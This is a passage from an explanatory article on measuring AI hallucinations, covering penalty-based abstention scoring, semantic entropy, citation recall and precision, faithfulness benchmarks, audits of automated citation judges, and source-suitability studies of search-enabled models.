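This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering pays only when the probability of being right exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, one with 70% has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty as 2, a slip that would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

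The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5, where models A and B from the ten-question example tied. With no penalty, A wins 7 to 5, and with a penalty of 3, it loses −2 to 2. Unless a model is always right, no single way of answering is best at every penalty, so the model can adjust its answers to the penalty only if it is given the penalty.

The rule also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. At t = 0.75 it will answer, because 80% confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, but it will lose an average of 0.6.

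### Whether models follow a stated rule

For the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated the rule in an equivalent form, as partial credit of t for abstaining, and set t to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. The models abstained more as t rose. Telling them the rule also improved their scores. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 when told the rule and 0.05 when not. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

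*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models at increasing stated penalties for wrong answers, on questions ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to expert problems (Humanity's Last Exam). The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to abstain on most of them. Their decisions mostly matched the best policy at penalties up to about 5, but agreement fell sharply from 10 upwards. The agreement at low penalties is weak evidence that the models were taking the penalty into account, because a model that always answered would often match the best policy there too.

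A model can also abstain too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered 1,000 four-option questions, then answered them again with permission to abstain. The researchers modelled the chance of abstention from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, which they estimated from 20 runs of GPT-4o. Moon reports from this work that confidence did predict abstention, and that large models abstained more at higher stated thresholds, but that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. If those questions also had four options, blind guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a model that abstained only when its confidence was below the threshold would never have abstained.

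Moon's own experiment separates abstaining from following the threshold. It used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training in four families. For 500 short-answer questions, Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
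|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as t rose, but raising t had almost no effect on abstention, while adding the extra line had a very large one. With the line, the models already abstained so often at t = 0.5 that the rate had little room to rise. Without it, the rate fell slightly as t rose, and for up to 40% of its questions, one model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

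These models may have had no usable estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon also supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but on ordinary questions with the extra line, they still abstained only about three points more often at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. The four frontier models in the test by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the threshold, so Moon's results probably should not be extended to the largest systems.

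Small models seem to contain information about when to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

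They traced this to the order of processing. Parts of the network that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often. However, the unanswerable questions either had no answer or lacked necessary information. It may be harder for a model to detect that it never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday.

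### Moving the decision outside the model

If a model does not apply a threshold reliably, another program can apply it. Moon converted P(True) into a calibrated probability and released an answer only when that probability was above t. Raising t necessarily reduces the share of questions answered, which fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At t = 0.5, this filter scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested it on another, PopQA, with t = 0.75, it scored below a system that never answers.

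Terven and colleagues compared such a filter with two training methods, using Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model according to the penalty rule produced no consistent gain. The second method left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, on 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong, to decide which new answers to release. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On NQ-Open, a different question set, the selector beat the filter but still did worse than never answering.

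Training the answering model to follow thresholds has also proved fragile. Moon trained one model on prompts with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered over 90%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times. A model that is guessing will tend to give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three dates for Kalai's birthday. Simply comparing the texts would exaggerate the disagreement, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers with equivalent meanings before measuring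 how much they vary. In its simplest form the measure is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If ten answers to the question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge divide into seven for 1932, two for 1923 and one for 1930, H is about 0.80, and if all ten give different years it is 2.30. A system can abstain whenever H is above some limit. A high value is not always a sign of error, since a request to name any French river could produce ten different true answers.

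A low H doesn't always mean the answers are true either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Two groups of answers can give an H of at most 0.69, so by this measure these wrong answers were more consistent than those in the bridge example, where seven out of ten were correct.

Results in the 2026 version of their paper show roughly how many errors remain after a simple check for agreement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. The model kept its first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. This check is cruder than semantic entropy but relies on the same idea. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's accuracy minus its average score with a one-point penalty for errors, so they may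 be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. More than a third of Claude's answers that passed were still wrong. Some of these may have passed because two guesses happened to match, or because the model misjudged two answers as consistent, but many are presumably errors that it would repeat however often it was asked. The check also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

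Sampling can miss errors that a model repeats, because it measures only how much the model's answers vary. A superstition common in the training text, or a faulty page in the input, can lead the model to place nearly all its probability on the same false answer. Terven and colleagues note that semantic entropy is designed to detect arbitrary errors, which its inventors call confabulations, and that systematic errors can get past any method based on agreement. Catching systematic errors requires evidence from outside the model's own samples, such as answers that people have already marked or a document that gives the right answer.

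## When a source supports a claim

A document can provide outside evidence for an answer only if it supports the answer's specific claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) turned this requirement into a test called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A claim passes if a generic reader, given the source, would confidently accept the sentence "According to this source, [claim]." If a page wrongly gives 1923 as the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, then "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1923" is correct, so the claim passes even though it is false. The claim that the bridge opened in 1932, the true year, fails against the same page.

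The claim also has to be clear by itself. "It opened that year" isn't, so a tester first works out from the conversation what "it" and "that year" refer to. The source has to be something a reader can find, such as a particular page or passage. "Historians agree" doesn't identify one. The test doesn't cover whether the source is credible.

Most automated tests check for entailment instead of relying on a reader's judgement. Strictly, a text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Researchers who train models to recognise entailment usually use a slightly looser definition, in which a person who believed the text would naturally infer the claim. In this task, known as natural language inference (NLI), the model classifies whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

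A specific statement can entail a vaguer one, but not the reverse. For example, "Work on the bridge lasted from 1923 to 1932" entails "Work on the bridge lasted more than five years". A system can therefore make its claims easier to support by making them vaguer. Shared words are a poor guide to whether a source supports a claim. A page with the sentence "Some guidebooks wrongly say that the bridge opened in 1923" contains every word of the false claim "the bridge opened in 1923" but does not support it.

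### Citation recall and citation precision

A sentence can make several claims, and a source may support only some of them, so testers often split an answer into single claims before checking it. Splitting can change the score. If a source supports two of the three claims in a sentence, the score is 0 out of 1 when testers count sentences and 2 out of 3 when they count claims.

Two measures then describe the whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting the claim they are attached to. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both with an entailment model in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Consider this short answer, in which the brackets stand for links:

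"Work on the Sydney Harbour Bridge began in 1923 (page A). The bridge opened in 1932 (page B). Its arch spans 503 metres. Dorman Long built it (page C)."

| Claim | Cited page | Content of the page | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began in 1923 | A, a history of the bridge | Gives 1923 for the start and 1932 for the opening | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | B, a page for tourists | Describes the bridge but gives no dates | No |
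| The arch spans 503 metres | None | – | No |
| Dorman Long built it | C, a history of the engineering firm | Names the bridge as the firm's work | Yes |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. All four claims are true, so the truth rate is 100%. Removing the link to page B would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Replacing it with a link to page A would raise precision to 100% and recall to 75%.

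A system could also attach all three pages to every claim. Recall would again be 75%, because page A gives the opening date. But only three of the twelve citations would support their claims, so precision would fall to 25%, and a reader might have to open all three pages to check a claim. Testers report both measures because citing more pages can raise recall but tends to lower precision.

Some claims need more than one source. "The bridge opened nine years after work began" is supported if one page gives the start date and another gives the opening date, but a test that checks each page separately would find no support. Gao and colleagues instead test all the pages cited for a claim together. They count a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the claim alone and the remaining citations support it just as well without it, so both bridge pages would count as useful.

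### Faithfulness, factuality and FActScore

Papers use several names for source support, some of which suggest truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew the distinction that many later papers use. A summary is faithful if the document it summarises supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. A summary that repeats the faulty page's date of 1923 for the opening is faithful but not factual, and correcting the year to 1932 would make it factual but no longer faithful.

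Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted the same distinction in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but noted that other researchers treat the source document as the "fact". Under that convention, "factual consistency" means the same as faithfulness. Readers therefore need to know what the tester compared the claims with before they can safely interpret a factuality score.

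FActScore, a widely used measure, shows why this matters. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (statements with a single piece of information), and checked the pieces against Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = (atomic facts that the reference text supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer)

averaged over the answers that a model gives. Its authors describe it as factual precision. It differs from citation recall because the tester chooses the reference text, and the model may never have seen or cited that text.

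Suppose a biography contains 20 atomic facts and Wikipedia supports 16 of them, so the score is 80%. One of the 16 is false, but Wikipedia contains the same error. Two of the other four are true but were printed only in a local newspaper. So 17 of the 20 statements are true, or 85%. If the tester used the newspaper's archive as the reference text instead, the score would change, even though the same 17 statements would still be true. For famous people with carefully checked articles, the score is probably a good estimate of the truth rate. For obscure people, a low score may mean mainly that Wikipedia has little about them.

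### Claims with no clear verdict

Even when the reference text is fixed, it can be unclear whether it supports a claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) traces much of the difficulty to background knowledge. One of its source documents reports that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person ever to wear a green jacket, and that he got his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, and will say that the document supports the summary. Other readers will find nothing in it about winning the Masters. The generic reader in the AIS test doesn't settle the matter, because the definition doesn't specify how much that reader knows about golf.

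To deal with such cases, Qiang Ding and colleagues define their labels by logical implication. D is the document, E is knowledge of the world outside it, s is the sentence under test, and ⊨ means "implies". They built a benchmark called VeriGray from 2,044 sentences in summaries by several models, with these results:

| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | 74% |
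| Contradicting | D ⊨ not s | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D with E does not imply s | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D with E does | 9% |
| Ambiguous | The label depends on how one reads the sentence or the document | under 1% |

If a tester accepts claims that need outside knowledge, 83% of the sentences have support; otherwise, 74% do. The choice matters more for some models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. A strict tester would therefore fail roughly 22% of its sentences and a lenient one 6%, even if they agreed on the facts.

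Other examples are easier to overlook than the green jacket. One document mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize but doesn't give the date, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Annotators of an earlier benchmark had all accepted the year as supported. Another summary is ambiguous. It says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

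The formal definitions draw the boundary in a better place, but it still isn't completely sharp. E leaves out knowledge of language, which a reader may always use. Someone could argue that in golf "a green jacket" simply means a Masters title, just as "the crown" can mean the monarchy. The document alone would then support the claim, because the claim would depend on what a phrase means instead of a fact about the world. VeriGray's labels also come from only two annotators, both graduate students in language processing, though they had to cite web pages for outside knowledge and review each other's work.

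Models have particular trouble with the doubtful cases. When these were excluded, the best detector, GPT-5 with access to the annotators' saved web pages, reached 84% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences). When they were included, the models mostly classed Out-Dependent sentences as supported. They presumably used information from their training and failed to detect that it was missing from the document. An automated judge may therefore pass a true claim that the cited page doesn't support, because the claim matches what the judge learned in training.

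### Testing the citations in research reports

This affects anyone who reads reports from "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and then write a report with links. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC published a test of such reports, *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130 and checked the citations in the reports the models wrote.

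The program splits a report into sentences and pairs each with its links. If a passage ends with a single link, the program attaches that link to all the preceding sentences that have none. It then fetches each linked page and makes three checks. "Link Works" tests whether the page opens. For the other two, a language model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence ("Relevant Content") and whether it supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates ("Fact Check"). A sentence fails Fact Check if the page contradicts it or lacks the information, or if the model's verdict is uncertain.

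In the results below, "valid reports" is the share of questions for which a model produced a report with usable citations, and "supported" is the Fact Check score.

| Model | Valid reports | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
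| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

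For the 11 frontier models (all except Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a link will usually find a relevant page. To find the unsupported claims, the reader has to compare each sentence with the page it cites, and few readers are likely to do that for every link in a long report.

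Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", but the judge compares each claim only with the cited page. The score is therefore close to citation recall for the sentences that have a citation, and it doesn't measure how many claims are true. Some of the 48% of GPT-5.4's claims that passed may have been false, with the same error on the cited page. Some of the 52% that failed were presumably true statements with the wrong link, like the opening date in the bridge example.

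OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored 39% to 59% for accuracy, while Anthropic's scored 52% to 77%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between the number of citations and accuracy, because the ranges overlap, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same score, and the companies' models differ in many ways besides how much they cite.

#### Support and the number of searches

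In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning actions such as running a search, for two models. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

| Permitted tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

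The average fall was 42 percentage points, with a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. In their view, the models still find suitable pages, but with more material to combine, they more often attach a fact to the wrong page or merge facts from different pages.

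The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a more ordinary one. An agent that reads more pages can write sentences that draw on several of them, while the program tests each sentence against one page at a time. A sentence that needs two pages would fail against both, as "nine years after work began" would in the bridge example. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports. The paper doesn't give the number of claims at each depth, so a report with 150 permitted calls could have a lower share of supported claims but more supported claims in total.

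The sample sizes are also unclear. No whole number of reports out of 130 gives the 83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% or 16.7% listed among the shares of valid reports in the main test. All the published shares fit 30 questions per model, in which case Pixtral Large's results come from five reports. The depth experiment may also have been small, since 11 claims out of 14 would give its figure of 79% (78.6% before rounding). The two experiments don't agree very well. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but at most 37% in the depth experiment when it was allowed 70 or more. The direction of the trend is fairly convincing because both models show it over seven settings. I would not rely on the exact figure of 17% or on small differences between models in the main table.

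### How reliable the automated judges are

The remaining doubt is about the judge, the model that decided whether pages supported claims. Onweller and colleagues don't name it. They calibrated it by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they don't report how often it agreed with the reviewers. For the relevance check, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. They don't say whether the same limit applied to the support check. If it did, claims supported only further down a long page would have failed. They acknowledge that a judge may also favour text generated by the same model.

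Researchers published audits of such judges in the same year. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight cheap automatic scorers, from simple counts of shared words to models trained on entailment. They used four sets of answers in which people had marked whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. The results are AUROC values for telling supported sentences from unsupported ones, with 0.5 as chance. They differed sharply between a set with short claims (AttributedQA) and one with long answers (LFQA):

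| Scorer | Short claims | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MiniCheck (a model built to check claims against documents) | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The entailment model was best on short claims but almost useless on the long answers in LFQA, even when it was given more of the text to read. Length doesn't fully explain this, because the same model ranked first on HAGRID, another set of long answers. A second entailment model, trained differently, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the poor result there is not a failure of entailment models in general.

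Word similarity worked well on LFQA, but it may not work as well elsewhere. "A Taylor series is a finite sum" and "a Taylor series is an infinite sum" share almost all their words, but they contradict each other. A scorer that relies on similarity can do well only where most unsupported sentences differ from the evidence in topic or wording, which was probably the case in LFQA.

No scorer stayed close to the best on all four sets. Tianyu Ding and colleagues tried choosing the scorer for each set that did best on average on the other sets, which lost an average of 0.17 AUROC against the best choice for each set. Always using MiniCheck lost only 0.04. A prompted large language model avoided the collapse on LFQA, but it wasn't always best, cost about 100 times as much, and could give different verdicts on the same pair. In a check of 160 examples, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with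 each other but only moderately with people, so two judges that agree may be making the same mistake.

#### Judges that reject good citations

Another PwC team, including several of the same people, tested judges on the task from *Cited but Not Verified*. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) produced a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Some claims had wrong dates or reversed causes, and others linked to real pages on the wrong topic. One edited claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but didn't support the claim. Six language models labelled all 624 claim-citation pairs, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disagreements.

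The cited page supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115. Planted errors don't fully explain this low rate. About 250 pairs should have been free of them, so the cited pages must have supported fewer than half of the unedited claims.

Eight models then acted as judges. Their F1 scores for finding supported pairs ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where F1 is high only if a judge accepts most supported pairs and few unsupported ones. The differences were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of planted errors, depending on the type. They more often erred by rejecting supported pairs. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

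Error rates like these could change the PwC results considerably. If s is the true share of supported claims, m the share of supported claims that a judge rejects, and f the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, then

reported share = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Leung and colleagues report m for both judges, and the judges' F1 scores imply that f is about 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4's reported share in the main test was 48%. The true share would be about 50% if the unnamed judge had GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, and about 89% if it had GPT-OSS-120B's.

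But the judge can't have been as strict as GPT-OSS-120B with every model. A judge that strict would accept only 53% of the claims in a report with perfect citations, and the actual judge accepted 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The decline with search depth also remains after correcting for judge error. GPT-5.4's reported 17% at 150 permitted calls would mean a true share of supported claims of 4% with one judge's error rates, or 28% with the other's. Both are far below the 79% reported at two calls. Judge error could account for much of the gap between relevance and support in the main test, but it could explain the decline only if the judge became much stricter as searches grew longer.

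These corrections are rough, because a judge's error rates on one deliberately faulty report may not apply to ordinary reports. The labels also began as verdicts by six language models, two of which were later among the eight judges. The human reviewer may have been inclined to accept a verdict when all six agreed.

#### Errors in the human labels

Labels that people produce without such help have a different problem. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked at benchmarks in which annotators labeled each summary as either faithful or unfaithful. One unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is supported.

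Five open-weight models judged each sentence separately, and each model's sentence scores were combined by taking either the minimum, which is the stricter rule, or the average. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. On two of the four benchmarks, human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five judges, which is weaker evidence.

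Using automated judges to find fault with people could look circular, so Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. They found that the judges' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also manually reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. On one benchmark, 40% of the summaries people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged.

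Developers usually choose a support judge by how well it agrees with human labelers. If the labelers accept an occasional unsupported sentence, a judge that also accepts it will score higher than one that catches it, so the developer will pick the more lenient judge.

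## Whether the source is reliable and whether the answer came from it

Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and links to a page with the same error. The page supports the claim, but a reader may still ask whether people should believe a page of that kind about the dates of bridges, which is a question of source suitability. The reader may also ask whether the chatbot got the year from the page or already had it and added the link afterwards, which is a question of the answer's origin.

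Whether a cited source is reliable and whether the answer came from it are separate questions. If the chatbot copied the year from a careless travel blog, the link shows where the answer came from, but the source is unreliable. If it instead learned the correct year, 1932, in training and then looked for a page that agreed, it might link to an excellent museum page that had no effect on the answer.

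### Suitable and unsuitable sources

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured suitability with a dataset called CITETRACE. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming, where good answers take expertise and companies have something to sell. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026 they put every question to ten models from five companies, all with web search. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations, of which they could evaluate 761,495.

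A language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the judge. It labelled each cited page with one of ten subjects and one of six types of publisher. A table fixed in advance then gave each combination a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. These are five of its ten rows:

| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
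| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A blog is a suitable source for a recipe but not for a drug dosage. Forums get the top score on programming because developers test one another's answers there. Ten specialists in each subject independently rated the combinations of source type and subject, and every score in the table was less than two points from their consensus.

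The scores apply to types of page rather than individual pages, so a cardiologist's careful blog about heart disease gets a 1, while a government tourism page gets a 4 even if it gives the wrong year for the bridge.

The judge also compared each cited passage with the page. In 24.5% of citations the page did not contain the claim at all, and in another 6.1% it contained only loosely related material. Seo and colleagues say that these citations, 30.6% of the total, "distort their sources". That figure excludes citations where the claim overstated the page (7.1%) or the page contradicted the claim (1.1%). With those included, 38.8% of citations lacked full support.

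Unsuitable sources made up 27.1% of citations overall and 38.3% in medicine, law and finance. In a third check, 5.1% of pages had the wrong purpose for the question, such as a sales page cited for a plain fact. The table below gives the results for each model. The last column is the share of its answers with at least one citation that failed any of the three checks.

| Model | Support failures | Suitability failures | From official bodies | From blogs | Answers with a failure |
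|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 13% | 32% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12% | 35% | 90% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13% | 36% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13% | 33% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12% | 33% | 94% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 16% | 34% | 94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 40.5% | 24.8% | 20% | 27% | 95% |
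| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 42% | 5% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19% | 26% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31% | 13% | 90% |

GPT-5 mostly chose respectable sources, but 42.3% of its citations failed to support the claims they were attached to. Claude Haiku 4.5's citations rarely had this problem, but 30.1% of them went to unsuitable sources. Asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Haiku cited a fitness company's blog, and the cited text matched the blog almost word for word.

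The example used to illustrate GPT-5's fault is less convincing. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and linked to a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled the claim fabricated, and a keyword search found no "99.4%" on the page. But the figure can be calculated from the page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which give a death rate of about 0.6%.

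Haiku's low rate may also be partly due to how Seo and colleagues collected the text they judged. They used the last two sentences before each link for OpenAI's models, but the "cited_text" field that comes with each citation for Anthropic's. If that field holds a quotation from the page, as its name and the blood donation example suggest, the judge was largely comparing the page with itself, and the 12.3% would be weak evidence about Haiku's answers.

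Seo and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between support and suitability. Across the ten models, those that rank better on one do tend to rank worse on the other (the rank correlation is about −0.85). However, the models come from only five companies, and the pattern depends mainly on OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, Perplexity and Google all have suitability failure rates of about 31%, although their support failure rates range from 13% to 32%. The trade-off also looks avoidable, because the support failure rate of Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was 16 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary Sonar, while its suitability failure rate was only 1.5 points higher.

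The researchers suspect that each company's search system matters more than the model, because the company explains 88% to 96% of the variance in the models' average citation-quality scores. The model that wrote an answer explains about 9% of the variation in individual support scores and 4% in suitability scores. The search systems may well be important, but nobody outside the companies could test this by holding the search results fixed and changing the model.

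### Whether the failures are independent

Seo and colleagues argue that the three kinds of failure occur independently. If so, the share of citations with all three should equal the product of the separate rates:

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.42%

The actual share was also 0.42%, or 3,174 citations. But the product can match the actual share even when the failures are related, because one pair of failures that occurs together less often than it would by chance can offset another that occurs together more often.

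The published figures allow a further check. Support failures affected 30.6% of citations, and 22.2% had a support failure and no other, so 8.4% combined it with at least one other failure. Independence would give

0.306 × [1 − (1 − 0.271)(1 − 0.051)] ≈ 9.4%

Another 19.8% of citations failed only on suitability and 2.2% only on purpose. With these figures it is possible to solve for each pair:

| Pair of failures | Expected if independent | Implied by the published rates |
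|---|---|---|
| Support and suitability | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Support and purpose | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Suitability and purpose | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The two failures are not quite independent. About 33% of citations to suitable sources failed on support, compared with 24% of those to unsuitable ones. Differences between models explain part of this, since GPT-5 combines good sources with poor support. But if the two failures were independent within each model, the overlap would still be about 7.8%, so the same tendency probably exists within models. This may be because a blog post written to answer a common question is easier to match to a sentence than an official table of estimates.

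These departures from chance are modest, and a check of support alone would still have passed about three quarters of the citations to unsuitable sources.

### How firm the CITETRACE rates are

A single automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, assigned all the labels. On samples of 200, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.5% of support labels, 83.5% of subjects and 83% of publisher types. A suitability score depends on both the subject and the publisher type. If errors in the two were unrelated, both labels would be right about 69% of the time, though many errors would not move a source across the cut-off. The samples contained extra examples of rare labels, so the judge may do better on ordinary citations.

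The failure rate depends heavily on where the cut-off is set, because most of the unsuitable sources scored 2 and a third of all sources scored 3, just above it. The rate is 27.1% when scores of 1 and 2 count as failures. It would be 5.6% if only a 1 counted, and about 60% if a 3 counted too.

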